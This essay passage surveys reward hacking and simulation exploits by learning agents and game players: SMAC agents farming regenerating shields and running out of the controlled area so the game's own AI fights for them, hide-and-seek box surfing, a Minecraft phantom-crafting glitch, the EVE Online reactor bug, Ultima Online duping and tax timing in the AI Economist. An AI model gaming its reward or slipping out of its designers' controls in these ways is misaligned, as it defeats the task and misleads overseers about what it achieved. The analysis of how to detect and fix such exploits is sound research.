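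Nick Cheney and his collaborators had a similar problem when they evolved the body shapes of soft robots. To save computation, their simulator used longer time steps for bodies with fewer cells, on the assumption that these were more stable. The robots evolved bodies of only a few cells, which made the time steps so long that a robot's lowest cells could sink into the floor before the simulator detected a collision. The simulator then pushed the cells back up to correct the overlap, and the robots used these free pushes to vibrate across the ground.

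The researchers wanted to see what bodies would evolve, but the exploit rewarded robots for having hardly any body. In response, they increased the damping at ground contact, raised the minimum body size and changed how the simulator chose its time steps.

Creatures can also get free energy when the physics is correct. Sims scored his walking creatures on their average speed over ten simulated seconds, and some evolved into tall, rigid shapes that fell over. Falling turned their potential energy into speed, as it would in the real world. But the creatures had spent nothing to become tall, much as early PolyWorld parents had spent nothing to provide for their young. A conservation check that began with the trial would have missed this because the creatures already had the energy by then. Sims dealt with the problem by letting each creature settle before measuring its speed.

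Sims warned in 1994 that evolving creatures would "inevitably" discover and exploit any bug that leaked energy, even a rounding error. The cases support the warning in general, but "inevitably" is too strong. Lehman and colleagues selected their anecdotes from 90 submissions by researchers about surprises in their own work. A leak that no creature used would probably not produce an anecdote, so we cannot use the collection to estimate what share of leaks evolving creatures find.

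Evolution can miss opportunities. Some of Ray's Tierra runs stopped at programs of 27 or 30 instructions, although a 22-instruction program was possible. Energy leaks can presumably go undiscovered in the same way, but a designer can't rely on that, since a longer run or a different starting population may expose a leak that earlier runs missed. Learning agents pose the same danger, as researchers later saw when such agents exploited the physics of a hide-and-seek game.

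## Team games: the game's own AI, its physics and its shields

Agents trained by reinforcement learning have found similar faults in team games. Most of the evidence here comes from two projects from around 2019, a set of battles in the video game StarCraft II and a simulated game of hide-and-seek. Agents in these games have no energy budget. In the StarCraft battles they were meant to direct their own fighting, and in hide-and-seek they were meant to move themselves and their tools by ordinary physical means, but agents in both games found ways around this.

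### One learner for every unit

In a full game of StarCraft II, players gather resources, build armies and fight. *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019) keeps only the fighting and uses it to test cooperation. Its benchmark, SMAC, has 14 scenarios, each a battle between two armies. A separate learning agent controls each soldier, or unit, in one army. The game's built-in AI, a hand-written script, controls the whole of the other army.

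Each learner sees only what is within 9 units of it and can attack only enemies within 6. It can move in four directions, attack a chosen enemy or stop. The training algorithm may use information about the whole battlefield, but a trained agent must act only on its own observations. All agents on the team receive the same reward. The team loses if time runs out. The benchmark's main measure is the share of battles won.

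To win, the agents have to coordinate. They should concentrate their fire on one enemy at a time without wasting shots on an enemy that is about to die. In one scenario, three Stalkers face five Zealots. The Stalkers shoot from a distance, while the Zealots fight at close range and are stronger in this matchup. The Stalkers can win only by alternately retreating and shooting, so that the Zealots keep chasing them without landing many blows.

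Samvelyan and colleagues took steps to make sure that the learners, and not the game, produced this behaviour. In ordinary StarCraft II, an idle unit automatically fights back when attacked, so a team that had learned nothing would still do some of the fighting. The designers gave the learners copies of the usual units with this response switched off, and left the enemy's units unchanged. The short attack range also stops agents from ordering an attack on a distant enemy and leaving the game to steer the unit there.

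### Paid twice for the same shield

Teams rarely win early in training, so the designers added a shaping reward for damage to enemy units' health and shields. Units of the Protoss, one of the StarCraft races, have a shield that absorbs damage before their health drops and regenerates if they aren't hit for a while. In an account for Dharna and colleagues' 2026 collection, Mikayel Samvelyan recalls that the agents learned to hold off killing Protoss enemies. They let the shields regenerate, then depleted the shields again and repeated the cycle.

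*Value-based CTDE Methods in Symmetric Two-team Markov Game* (2022), which pits two learning teams against each other in SMAC, gives figures that show why letting shields regrow could be worthwhile. A Zealot has 100 health points and 50 shield points, so killing it before its shield regrows earns 150 points of damage reward. Each time the agents let the full shield grow back and remove it again, they earn another 50. A Stalker's shot does 13 points of damage to the Zealot's shield, compared with 12 to its health.

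Waiting has a price, though, because the learner discounts later rewards. Samvelyan and colleagues used a discount of 0.99 per step in their published experiments. Suppose that one round of waiting and shooting takes 40 steps. A reward at the end of it is then worth 0.99^40, or about 67 percent, of the same reward now. If the rounds could go on forever, their value at the moment the shield first falls would be

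50 · (0.67 + 0.67² + 0.67³ + …) ≈ 101

This barely exceeds the 100 points for depleting the Zealot's health, and any bonus for the kill or for winning would make killing it the better choice. With rounds of 30 steps, the value rises to about 142. The agents could also farm the shield for a while and then kill the Zealot before time ran out. Samvelyan says that the cycle maximised the agents' reward, which would make it the best policy under a faulty reward. Judging by these sums, that could depend on details such as how fast the shields recover and how large the reward for winning is.

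Dharna and colleagues report that the developers patched the exploit but don't say how. Subtracting reward whenever a shield recharged would have worked, because the gains and losses over each cycle would then cancel, as they do for the potential-based bonuses described earlier.

*JaxMARL* (2023), a library of fast multi-agent environments, includes an imitation of SMAC that removes Protoss shields and gives the units extra health instead. It justifies this partly on the grounds that shields recharge only after 10 seconds out of combat, which is unlikely to happen in these short battles. That is reasonable for ordinary play, but the agents in Samvelyan's account got their shields to recharge because it helped them. The scripted enemy may have made this easier, since *JaxMARL* also notes that SMAC's AI often doesn't chase retreating units hard.

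*SMAClite* (2023), another imitation, kept the recharging shields. It scales the reward so that destroying the whole enemy army should earn 20, but warns that the total can go higher because health and shields regenerate. The reward can therefore still count the same health or shield points twice. A total above 20 reveals this double counting, but a team that farms shields and then loses may stay below 20.

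### Leaving the battle to the script

In the second exploit, the agents left the fighting to StarCraft II's built-in AI. Jakob Foerster, another of SMAC's developers, recalls in the same collection that the team first saw rewards rising and assumed that the agents were learning to fight. The developers then found that the agents had learned to run out of the simulator's "field of control", where the game handed the units back to its own AI, which was fairly competent.

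SMAC is hard mainly because each unit has to act on a narrow local view. The game's built-in AI commands an army centrally, so if it took over the team in the same way, the agents gained a skilled substitute and also escaped those limits on information.

The script probably fought better than an untrained team but worse than a well-trained one. On a map with equal armies, the hand-off would set the script against itself, so it would probably win about half the time. Samvelyan and colleagues later used a method called QMIX to train teams that won more than 95 percent of test battles in all five scenarios they rated easy. At least on maps like these, the hand-off looks like a weaker policy that teams may settle on early in training, as the ore loop with the smaller refund was.

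SMAC's main measure would not have revealed this exploit, because a battle won by the script counts as a win. Teams farming shields are easier to spot if they run out of time, because their reward then rises without a matching rise in wins.

The developers fixed the fault by changing the environment's boundary logic so that the built-in AI could no longer intervene. The revised benchmark, *SMACv2* (2022), was a response to different weaknesses in the original.

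It is unclear which of the two exploits came first. Foerster places the hand-off in "the first experiments" without reward shaping. Dharna and colleagues write in their own text that the agents broke the simulator after the developers patched the shield exploit. Both accounts can be true if Foerster meant the first experiments without reward shaping and the team had already run others with it. If he meant the team's first experiments overall, the collection has the order backwards.

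The order of events affects what can be concluded about patches. If the shield exploit came first, agents found another gap after the developers closed one. If the hand-off came first, the developers may have created the shield exploit themselves when they added a reward for damage to help the learners. Both accounts are recollections published in August 2026, seven years after the benchmark, and neither dates the experiments.

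### Six rounds of hide-and-seek

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) tested whether competition alone would lead agents to use tools. They put one to three hiders and one to three seekers into a simulated arena with walls, two ramps and three to nine movable boxes. Agents could move, grab an object or lock it in place, and only the team that had locked an object could unlock it.

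Each game lasted 240 steps. The seekers could not move for the first 96, which gave the hiders time to prepare, and nobody earned reward during this phase. After that, each hider gained 1 point per step if the whole team was out of sight and lost 1 point if a seeker saw any of them. The seekers received the opposite reward. Agents received no reward for touching a box or a ramp.

The agents trained by self-play, and new strategies appeared after very long intervals. The approximate numbers of games below come from Baker and colleagues, except for the last, which comes from Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools*.

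| Games played | New strategy |
|---|---|
| From the start | Seekers chase and hiders run away |
| 25 million | Hiders build shelters from boxes and lock them |
| 100 million | Seekers use ramps to get over the walls |
| 110 million | Hiders drag the ramps to the edge of the arena and lock them |
| 380 million | Seekers ride on boxes to reach the shelters |
| 458 million | Hiders lock all the boxes before building |

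The standard model took 132 million games and 34 hours of training to reach the fourth strategy. Runs that learned from much smaller batches of experience never reached it.

The researchers had expected the locked ramps to end the contest. The next strategy, which they called box surfing, emerged only after another 270 million games. If they had stopped training when progress seemed complete, they would have missed a flaw in their simulator.

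### Pushing against nothing

Box surfing begins at a ramp that the hiders have locked at the edge of the arena. A seeker drags a box next to the ramp, climbs the ramp and steps onto the box. It then grabs the box beneath it and moves, and the box carries it across the arena to the hiders' shelter.

Outside a simulation, this would not work. To push itself forward, a person standing on a box has to push the box backwards with equal force. If the rider holds on to the box, the two pushes cancel:

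force on rider + force on box = F − F = 0

Only a force from outside, such as a push against the floor, can set the pair moving steadily. But in the hide-and-seek simulator, an agent moved by applying a force to itself, and the program didn't check whether it was touching the ground. With no opposite force on the box, a rider of mass m holding a box of mass M would speed up at a rate of

F / (m + M)

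less whatever friction took away.

The same rule was harmless on the ground, where it stood in for walking. Legs push against the floor, and a designer who isn't studying legs can reasonably leave them out. The rule gave agents free force only once they could get off the floor while holding something movable, so a test of agents moving on an empty floor would not have revealed the problem.

Baker and colleagues reported no fix for surfing. They let the game continue, and the hiders responded by locking the boxes, which used up time, their one scarce resource. Teams of two hiders locked 25 percent more boxes than a lone hider, and teams of three locked 36 percent more. But the hiders' reward kept falling even after they learned this defence. The researchers suspect that teams of one or two often couldn't lock every box before the seekers started moving.

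The paper presents surfing as the fifth of six stages of emerging skill, and Bowen Baker told Quanta Magazine that the team found it exciting, but the paper's closing discussion lists it among the unwanted results of small inaccuracies in the environment. Both descriptions seem fair. A seeker needs planning and control to bring a box to a ramp, climb and steer, but it can reach the shelter this way only because of the missing check.

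### Running away and losing the ramps

The hiders exploited faults too. Dharna and colleagues recount that the arena had no boundary in early versions, so hiders used their head start to grab a movable wall and run backwards forever, holding it between themselves and the seekers.

Accounts differ on how common this was. Dharna and colleagues write that the hiders would always win this way. Packt Hub, a technology site that summarised the findings at the time, says hiders learned it only "in rare cases". Both could be right, since the first may describe how well the strategy worked and the second how often hiders discovered it. The paper's own comparisons suggest that the number of players also mattered. In runs without walls, one hider facing one seeker learned to flee behind a box, and the contest stopped after two stages, but it reached four stages with one to three players on each side.

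The designers added walls and a penalty of 10 points for going too far outside an 18-metre square. A hider that stayed out of sight for the entire chase would earn 144 points, so a single deduction of 10 would not have been enough to discourage running away. The penalty presumably applied at every step outside, in which case running away would have lost a hider far more points than it gained.

OpenAI, where Baker's team worked, wrote in its post on the project that agents often find unintended ways to exploit an environment or its physics. One group of hiders pushed a ramp into a corner of the arena at just the right angle, and errors in how the simulator handled contact let the ramp pass through the wall, out of the seekers' reach.

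Removing a ramp from the arena protected hiders as well as dragging it away and locking it did, and in one respect better. Seekers need a ramp to climb onto a box, and they can still use a locked one. If both ramps were outside the arena, box surfing would be impossible. The exploit could therefore have ended the contest before either team learned the last two strategies, though nobody reports a run in which that happened.

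The sources don't describe a specific fix for the escaping ramps. But in a simpler version of the arena, Baker and colleagues penalised both teams for taking an object outside. Ramps could not be locked there, so hiders had more reason to get rid of them, but in the published runs they pulled the ramp into their room instead. Baker and colleagues don't say whether they added the penalty in response to the exploit.

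Seekers also used ramps in a way the designers hadn't intended. Packt Hub describes seekers that ran at a wall with a ramp at the right angle and launched themselves upwards. This resembles the way Sims's jumping creatures exploited a collision bug.

In another variant of the game, a penalty changed a behaviour without preventing it. Seekers tried to collect food and hiders tried to protect it. The researchers expected the hiders to build one large fort around the food, but during the preparation phase the hiders pushed the motionless seekers into a corner and walled them in with boxes. The rules stopped the seekers from moving themselves but allowed the hiders to move them.

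The researchers had penalised hiders for going near the walls after the preparation phase, to keep them close to the food. When they removed the penalty, trapping emerged after half as much training. When they extended it to the whole game, trapping took twice as long to appear, and the hiders learned to stay in the middle and use a long box to push the seekers into the corner. These results show that making a strategy less rewarding can lead to a more elaborate version of it. They don't show that a better-aimed penalty would fail, because this one was never meant to stop trapping.

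### What the agents could do in other tasks

Marc Toussaint, a computer scientist at the University of Stuttgart, asked in Quanta Magazine whether such work prepares agents for a single niche or for solving new problems. Baker and colleagues had tested this by retraining hide-and-seek agents on five new tasks and comparing them with agents trained from scratch and with agents previously rewarded for reaching unfamiliar situations.

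The hide-and-seek agents learned faster and scored higher than both groups on three of the five tasks:

- finding a box, locking it and returning to the starting point
- locking four boxes in an order they had to discover
- moving boxes to marked sites.

The advantage was slight in each case. On the fourth task, remembering how many boxes had moved out of sight to either side, they did slightly worse than the agents trained on unfamiliarity. On the fifth, building a shelter around a cylinder, they took longer than agents starting from scratch to reach the same score.

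The last result is the most surprising, because hiders had spent hundreds of millions of games building shelters. The researchers conjecture that the agents' skills had become so closely tied to the original game that they were hard to reuse. Whatever the cause, the result shows that skill in the game did not guarantee skill outside it.

The tests also give some evidence on whether surfing explains the gains. They used the same kinds of objects and the same actions as the game, so the faulty force was still present. However, four of the five tasks had no ramps, which agents needed to get onto a box. Hide-and-seek agents did better on three tasks, and two of those had no ramps, so surfing itself cannot explain those two improvements. It might have helped in the third, the task with four boxes, where agents used ramps to get from room to room.

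Baker and colleagues also tested agents taken from each of the six stages. With each stage, agents got better at locking a box and returning, and those from the sixth did 20 percent better than those from the first. Skill at remembering hidden boxes started very high and then disappeared. On the building tasks, agents from the first stage, before any tool use, did about as well as later ones.

Performance on the first of these tasks kept rising while seekers learned to surf and hiders learned to stop them. Learning the defence may have helped, since finding and locking every box is close to what the task requires, and a single network learned both teams' roles. But performance had been rising before any seeker surfed, and the researchers did not train a comparison group in a simulator without the fault, so the results do not show whether surfing helped, slowed or made no difference to the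 learning of useful skills.

### Labour, force and double payment

The StarCraft hand-off is the clearest example of free labour among these cases. The learners were supposed to produce every command themselves, but by crossing a boundary they got a ready-made program to do it. A record of which program issued each order would have exposed the exploit, while energy and ore stocks would have looked normal.

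Box surfing and the launches from ramps gave agents free force. Checking the arena's total momentum would not be enough to detect surfing, because even an agent walking normally gained momentum from a force with no opposite reaction. A test would also have to check whether the agent was touching the ground. Agents who pushed ramps through the wall broke a simpler rule, that objects should stay in the arena, and counting the ramps there at the end of each game would have revealed the loss. Agents could run endlessly because the designers had not limited where they could go. Movement used no resources for any agent, so endless running did not bypass a resource requirement.

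The case of the recharging shields belongs under faulty rewards. The agents aimed and fired as the rules required, waited for their weapons to be ready again, and risked return fire each time. The enemy's shields recovered as the designers of StarCraft II intended. Only the reward was wrong, because it added up all the damage the agents did, whereas the designers of the reward cared about how much of the enemy army was left.

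## Goods and income without the cost: crafting glitches, duplication and tax timing

A fault in resource accounting can also give agents finished goods. In Minecraft, an agent OpenAI trained obtained items without using up the materials for them. The agent had no opponents or teammates, so the case shows how getting items this way can affect a single learner.

### Phantom items in Minecraft

Minecraft players craft materials into tools that let them gather better materials. They turn wood into planks and planks into a crafting table, where they can make a wooden pickaxe. That pickaxe mines the stone for a better one, and the sequence eventually leads to iron and diamonds. In *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) set agents the goal of making a diamond pickaxe within ten minutes of starting a new world.

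The agents played with a mouse and keyboard, as people do, which made learning by trial and error alone almost hopeless. Chopping a single log takes 60 attack actions in a row. The researchers therefore first trained a general "foundation model" to imitate the play in about 70,000 hours of online video. They made a second, "early-game model" by training the foundation model further on about 3,000 hours of players starting new worlds. They then trained both models with reinforcement learning.

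The agent was rewarded for items it obtained on the way to the diamond pickaxe, most of them only up to a fixed quantity. The first crafting table, wooden pickaxe and stone pickaxe each earned 1 point, and additional ones earned nothing. An iron pickaxe earned 4 points and a diamond pickaxe 8.

In the glitch Dharna and colleagues describe, the agent clicked on an item in the game's recipe book and closed the inventory before the crafting grid had filled. The item then appeared in the inventory, although the agent had consumed no materials. The game did not record a crafting event, and the agent could not use the item, but the reward function counted it as obtained and gave the full reward.

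A phantom crafting table therefore earned the agent a point but couldn't be used to make a wooden pickaxe, which requires a real table. The agent could still make a real table afterwards, but the limit on rewarded items may have removed most of its reason to. If the phantom counted as the one rewarded table, a real table would earn nothing until the agent used it to make a pickaxe.

We can estimate the glitch's effect on learning. Skilled players make their first wooden tools about 420 actions after their first crafting table, and the learner discounted rewards by a factor of 0.999 per action. When the agent makes the table, the pickaxe's point is therefore worth 0.999^420, or about 0.66. Suppose a novice with a real table goes on to make a pickaxe one time in 100. Ignoring later items, the real table is then worth 0.0066 points to an agent that has already collected the phantom's point,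 compared with 1.0066 to one that has not. The glitch would remove more than 99 percent of the incentive to learn to make a real table, which all later tools require.

An agent that settles for a phantom table gets a quick point but gives up the 12 points available for iron ore, iron ingots and an iron pickaxe. Dharna and colleagues suggest that an agent that can already make better tools will abandon the glitch even if it finds it again. If so, the glitch is a trap like the ore-and-soldier loop with the smaller refund, and an agent that starts with some toolmaking skill can escape it.

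The early-game model seems to have had that head start. Dharna and colleagues report that it never exploited the glitch, and they hypothesize that its extra training had given it a stronger tendency to gather wood and craft tables properly. After reinforcement learning, it made iron pickaxes in over 80 percent of games, found diamonds in almost 20 percent and made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5 percent. Skilled human players did so in 57, 15 and 12 percent of games, respectively.

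### How much the glitch explains

The researchers also hypothesised that the glitch was the main reason why agents trained directly from the foundation model failed. Dharna and colleagues write that these agents could not even learn the prerequisites for making a pickaxe. This conflicts with the 2022 paper, in which the agent trained from the foundation model learned to make furnaces and to mine iron ore, which requires a stone pickaxe. That agent got stuck at smelting iron and reached a reward of about 13, compared with 25 for the agent trained from the early-game model. Baker and colleagues, who do not mention the glitch, thought the foundation model was so unlikely to smelt an ingot that reinforcement learning had too little to build on.

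The two works share an author, Jeff Clune, and may describe different runs, since the team also did preliminary experiments with other settings. Another possibility is that the published agent made phantom furnaces. These would have earned the point for a furnace but smelted nothing, which matches where that agent stopped. This is a guess that neither work proposes.

It is also unclear whether the early-game model's head start was large enough to explain the difference. Before reinforcement learning, a larger version of the foundation model made 0.19 crafting tables per hour, and the extra training raised this 2.5-fold to about 0.5, compared with 5.44 for skilled players. Over more than a million games, even a small head start could have decided the outcome if it let the agent learn to use real tables before it came to rely on phantom ones. But each result comes from a single training run,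 so the difference could also be due to chance.

Forgetting may also keep agents stuck at the crafting table. During reinforcement learning, the researchers penalised agents for straying too far from their starting model. When they removed this penalty, even the agent trained from the early-game model obtained only logs, planks, sticks and crafting tables. The researchers thought the agent had probably lost its rarely used skills before those skills had earned any reward.

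The most direct test would have been to repair the glitch and train again from the foundation model, but neither work reports such a run. The case therefore illustrates well how an item obtained without using the required resources can stop an agent from learning, but it is weaker evidence that this happened here. The repair looks simple because the game did not count phantom items as crafted, so a reward for crafting events would have given the agent nothing for them.

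### Starbases that produced from nothing

In a shared economy, free goods created by a fault also affect people who don't know about it. In EVE Online, a space game, players mine, manufacture and trade in a single shared universe. Some own starbases, where reactors turn materials from moons into more valuable ones used to make advanced "Tech II" ships and equipment. In December 2008, the game's developer, CCP, discovered that some reactors were running without any materials.

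*War makes thieves and peace hangs them* (CCP Lilith, 2009) is the company's own account. Once an hour, a starbase's control tower went through its structures in order. If a reactor had its inputs, it used them up and set a marker to show that it had produced something, but it never held the product. A linked storage silo checked the marker from the previous hour and, if it was set, added a batch to its own stock.

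To save computing time, the control tower had been programmed to skip any reactor without supply links, since such a reactor could never start. The programmers had not considered a reactor that was already running when its owner cut the links. The control tower then stopped checking the reactor, so nothing cleared the marker, and the silo added another batch every hour without anyone supplying materials.

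All the high-end products that the exploiters made normally required dysprosium, promethium or both, which came from moons that were the rarest in the game and among the most fought over. With the exploit, a corporation (EVE's term for an organised group of players) could make these products without holding such a moon or buying from those who did. It still had to pay to build and run starbases, but that was a much smaller obstacle.

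CCP doesn't know exactly when the exploitation began. It confirmed that the bug had existed since February 2007 and, according to its *Update regarding the Starbase exploit* (2008), assumed that it went back to the introduction of player-owned starbases in November 2004. Players had reported the problem twice in October 2005 and once in October 2007. Staff treated each report as an isolated fault and closed one bug report because they couldn't reproduce it.

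The exploit stayed small for years, probably because running starbases cost too much for the goods to be worth it. Then a change to the game in late 2006 increased demand for Tech II materials, and prices rose. The corporations that knew about the bug expanded through 2007 and reached an industrial scale around the end of that year. The fault may have been in the game for about two years before it became profitable enough to spread. The absence of visible exploitation in a simulation is therefore weak evidence that its rules are sound, because a change elsewhere in the economy can make an old fault profitable.

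When CCP investigated, it found 232 faulty reactors at 178 starbases, owned by seven corporations. It estimated that the exploit had earned between 6 and 12 trillion ISK, the game's currency. Three corporations accounted for 88 percent of the 6.7 trillion that CCP attributed to the reactors still running.

### What the free goods did to prices

The 6.7 trillion ISK was only about 0.7 percent of the year's market trade, but the exploiters concentrated on a few materials. CCP staff roughly estimated that the exploit accounted for 35 percent of the market in ferrogel, one of the advanced materials (Engadget, 2008).

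Ferrogel's price fell through most of 2008 while the amount traded grew, and rose as soon as players learned of the exploit. The Deimos, a popular Tech II cruiser, sold for around 85 million ISK in the second half of 2008, and its price was falling slowly. It then rose to about 95 million, roughly its level at the start of the year. Prices for Tech II equipment that didn't need the affected materials showed no lasting rise.

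That comparison is good evidence that the rise in prices came from the affected materials and not from equipment getting more expensive in general. However, the rise doesn't measure how far the exploit had lowered prices, because speculators bought heavily when the news came out and CCP had just destroyed a large source of supply. The earlier fall is hard to interpret too. Ferrogel started to get cheaper around April, but CCP dates the largest operations to June and July. Some of the fall may have been a return to normal after a December 2007 game expansion pushed prices up.

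Still, the direction of the effect is clear. In EVE, the free goods competed with honestly produced ones, so they lowered the income of players who held rare moons and ran their reactors properly. An exploit known to only a few agents can therefore weaken the reward for a skill across the whole population. This did not happen in the invented ore game, where one agent's looping did not reduce what another earned by gathering. Players who bought Tech II ships in EVE presumably benefited from the lower prices, at least until the exploit ended.

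Market data did not reveal the fault, because demand was growing quickly and the extra supply looked like part of that growth. CCP staff also told Engadget that the exploiters used most of the materials in manufacturing or traded them outside the market. Comparing the ferrogel that reactors made with the raw material they used would have been more informative, because it doesn't depend on where the goods go afterwards.

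CCP fixed this by making the control tower check every reactor, whether or not it had supply links. It also destroyed all 178 starbases, banned 134 accounts and confiscated ships and money. It promised to monitor individual goods for anomalies instead of relying on general trends, and to change how it handled players' reports.

EVE's rules explicitly banned using bugs to create items or money from nothing, so the players had stronger reasons than any learning program to avoid the exploit. The ban also makes clear that creating them was meant to use resources even when the code didn't require it, which is often hard to establish in simulations. Players used the exploit anyway, and two of the seven corporations, including the one with the largest operation, were selling the proceeds for real money.

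### Copied chests in Ultima Online

Players of Ultima Online, a role-playing game launched in 1997, found ways to copy existing goods, a practice known as "duping". Ultima Codex's *Tim Cotten on The Time the “Ultima Online” Team Burned Down Dupers’* (2022) quotes Cotten, one of the game's developers, on why this was possible. The game divided each copy of its world among several servers. When a character crossed a border between two of them, the first server sent a copy of the character and all its information to the second, then destroyed the original.

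Two copies therefore existed briefly, and if something interrupted the transfer before the first server destroyed the original, the character's possessions could exist twice. Cotten considered bugs in this border code the most likely source of duplication. The usual protection is to make such a transfer atomic, so that either every step happens or none does.

Copying can create wealth much faster than a reactor that skips its inputs. A faulty EVE reactor made one batch an hour, so its owner had to build more reactors to get more goods. A player who can copy a chest and its contents can combine the contents of both chests and copy them again, doubling the total each round. If chests had unlimited capacity, ten rounds would turn one rare item into 1,024.

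A copy also looks exactly like the original, so developers cannot tell which of two identical items is legitimate. MMOBomb's *The Day Ultima Online Dev’s Didn’t Get Mad At Item Dupers* describes how Cotten watched two players drop chests in a particular area and end up with an extra one, contents included. He responded with a registry of the game's rarest items, which marked duplicates in a way only the developers could see.

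The team then burned down the dupers' houses in the game. PC Gamer quotes Cotten as saying that they destroyed dozens of homes and enjoyed it, but were told not to do it again. After that, customer service dealt with dupers, using the tools the team had built.

A patch meant to fix a game's economy can introduce a new exploit. Slashdot's *Ultima Online Patch Introduces Economy-Wrecking Bug?* relayed players' claims that a patch intended to strengthen the game's economy had let some people create hundreds of millions of gold pieces within a week. One player supposedly made more than 700 million, worth almost $10,000 at the time. The amounts are uncertain because these are second-hand claims about a bug that the developers had already fixed.

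### Moving income to save tax

*The AI Economist* (2020) describes a simulated economy in which four agents gather wood and stone, trade, and build houses to earn coins. Work counts against an agent's reward, and the agents differ in skill. A fifth learner, the planner, sets tax rates to balance total income and equality. Each run lasts 1,000 steps, divided into ten tax periods. At the end of each period, the simulation taxes each agent's income from that period and splits the revenue equally among the four.

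The agents learned to alternate between periods of high and low income, which lowered their tax. This works when the tax rate falls as income rises. Suppose an agent earns 200 coins over two periods. The table shows the total tax for different ways of spreading that income, under two invented schedules.

| Tax schedule | 100 coins in each period | 0 coins, then 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 40% up to 100 coins, 20% above | 80 | 60 |
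| 20% up to 100 coins, 40% above | 40 | 60 |

Under the first schedule, the agent saves 20 coins in tax by earning everything in one period, because half of its income then falls into the lower-rate bracket. Under the second, the same timing adds 20 coins to its tax. Agents should therefore alternate between high and low incomes only if tax rates fall somewhere within their range of incomes. *The AI Economist* reports this alternation under both of the schedules with falling rates that it tested, the planner's own and one based on the economist Emmanuel Saez's formula.

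In the 2020 version, the planner's rates were lower for incomes between 160 and 510 coins than for those above 510. In a later version, *The AI Economist* (2021), average rates were highest for incomes between 39 and 160 coins and lowest in the brackets on either side. An agent whose income sometimes rises well above 160 coins can benefit from the drop there, even if rates rise again at higher incomes.

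In the example, the saving of 20 coins reduces tax revenue by 20, so each of the four agents gets back 5 coins less. The agent that shifted its income is 15 coins better off, and the other three lose 5 each. Because the total number of coins doesn't change, a conservation check would not detect this, just as it would have missed the hyper-parasites that took processor time from other programs in Tierra.

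The 2020 paper illustrates the behaviour with one example run, in which the most skilled agent paid less tax than it would have on a steady income. The example shows that uneven income saved the agent tax, but not that the agent varied its income for that reason. An agent that collects materials for a while and then builds several houses would also have uneven income. A good test would be whether incomes become steadier when tax rates rise with income throughout, as in the US federal schedule, which the researchers also simulated.

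Agents could time their earnings under both the planner's tax schedule and the Saez formula, but the planner's schedule still scored 16 percent higher on the product of equality and total income. The planner was learning alongside the agents, so it could change the rates in response to what they did, whereas CCP's programmers had to find and fix the fault in their game by hand. But the planner was trained to raise its score, so it had no incentive to prevent tax timing that did little harm to the score.

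Whether this is a shortcut depends on what cost the design attaches to income. The agents spent the wood and stone for every house, did the work and owed exactly the tax the schedule required, so by that standard they were playing skilfully. One could object that the tax is meant to move money from high earners to low earners, and that an agent defeats this purpose when it pays less than a steady earner with the same total income. The evolved programs that slept forever also followed a rule as written while defeating its purpose.

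I would still call shifting income skilled play, because the simulation was built to study how workers respond to taxes, and a tax designer needs to know about this response. *The AI Economist* presents the behaviour as a sign of how rich the simulation is. Unlike the phantom crafting table, the tax saving doesn't replace productive work, since an agent has to earn a high income before it can save anything by timing it. Designers could remove the advantage by taxing each agent's average income over the whole run, and the agents would still have to gather, trade and build.

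## Exemptions that designers grant: cheating opponents, fast hands and free couriers

The players who copied chests in Ultima Online exploited a fault, but designers sometimes grant similar powers on purpose. A strategy game's hardest computer opponent may collect extra resources, and a research agent may see or act in ways that no human player can. These privileges don't need to be patched, but they affect how a win should be interpreted.

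### Opponents that cheat by design

The built-in AI that took over soldiers in the SMAC battles also plays full games of StarCraft II, at ten levels of difficulty. *Approximation Models of Combat in StarCraft 2* (2014) describes it as a fairly simple program meant mainly to help new players learn. At the "insane" level, its workers bring back 40 percent more minerals per trip than other players' workers. *TStarBots* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2018) identifies levels 8, 9 and 10 as the ones that cheat, with advantages that also include full sight of the map. Other players can see enemy units only when their own are close enough, a restriction known as the fog of war.

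These advantages make up for weak strategy. The game's online service sorts human players into seven leagues. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) puts the "Elite" level, the strongest that doesn't cheat, at around gold, the third league from the bottom. Sun and colleagues cite informal forum estimates that level 10 plays one or two leagues higher. An agent that beats level 10 has overcome a large handicap but may still be far weaker than a professional.

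Sun and colleagues built two agents that could beat all ten levels, but only on one map and with both sides playing Zerg, one of the game's three races. The first agent learned to choose among 165 ready-made actions, such as constructing a particular building, and trained for only a day or two on a single graphics processor. The second followed hand-written rules, which shows that beating a cheating opponent does not require learning. Both agents also had a privilege of their own, since they could give orders to each unit without selecting it first.

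An opponent's privileges also affect which skills a game tests. Hiding an army or faking an attack can win a game between humans, but it should achieve little against an opponent that sees the whole map.

Losses to a cheating opponent are hard to interpret too. In *JEV-Star* (2026), an agent that planned with the language model GPT-6 won both of its matches against level 7 but failed against level 8, which has a vision advantage. Five minutes into the game, the agent's army was worth 900 units of resources and its opponent's 1,525. Extra vision does not directly give the opponent more soldiers, and *JEV-Star* attributes the failure to an imbalance between the agent's economy and its army. With so few games, we can't tell how much the extra vision contributed.

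### AlphaStar against two professionals

Exemptions matter more when the agent under test has them. In December 2018, DeepMind's agent AlphaStar played five games of StarCraft II against each of two professionals, Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, and won all ten. AlphaStar had learned by imitating human games and then through self-play. Everyone played the Protoss race, which was MaNa's speciality but not TLO's.

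Human players see only part of the map in detail and have to keep moving the game's camera. AlphaStar received a list of all visible units and their properties, wherever they were on the map, though the fog of war still applied. It also sent its orders without using a mouse, so it never misclicked.

AlphaStar seemed slower than its opponents by the usual measure of speed, actions per minute (APM). DeepMind reported averages of 277 for AlphaStar, 390 for MaNa and 678 for TLO, and said AlphaStar took an average of 350 milliseconds to act on what it observed. Five days after announcing the results, DeepMind added that rapid-fire keys had inflated TLO's figure and that AlphaStar's bursts of effective actions were sometimes faster than either player's.

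An average can hide such bursts. A player who acts at 500 APM for five seconds and at 150 APM for the other 55 seconds averages about 180 APM over the minute. Oriol Vinyals, one of the project's leaders, said that AlphaStar's limit was 600 APM over any five seconds and 300 over any minute. AlphaStar could therefore take 50 actions in five seconds without spacing them evenly.

Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, looked at what the players were doing when they were fastest. In the second game against MaNa, AlphaStar peaked at 495 actions per minute over five seconds, compared with MaNa's 615. But MaNa reached his peak early in the game by switching rapidly between his workers and main building without giving them new orders, while AlphaStar reached its peak in battle, when most of its orders required precise timing.

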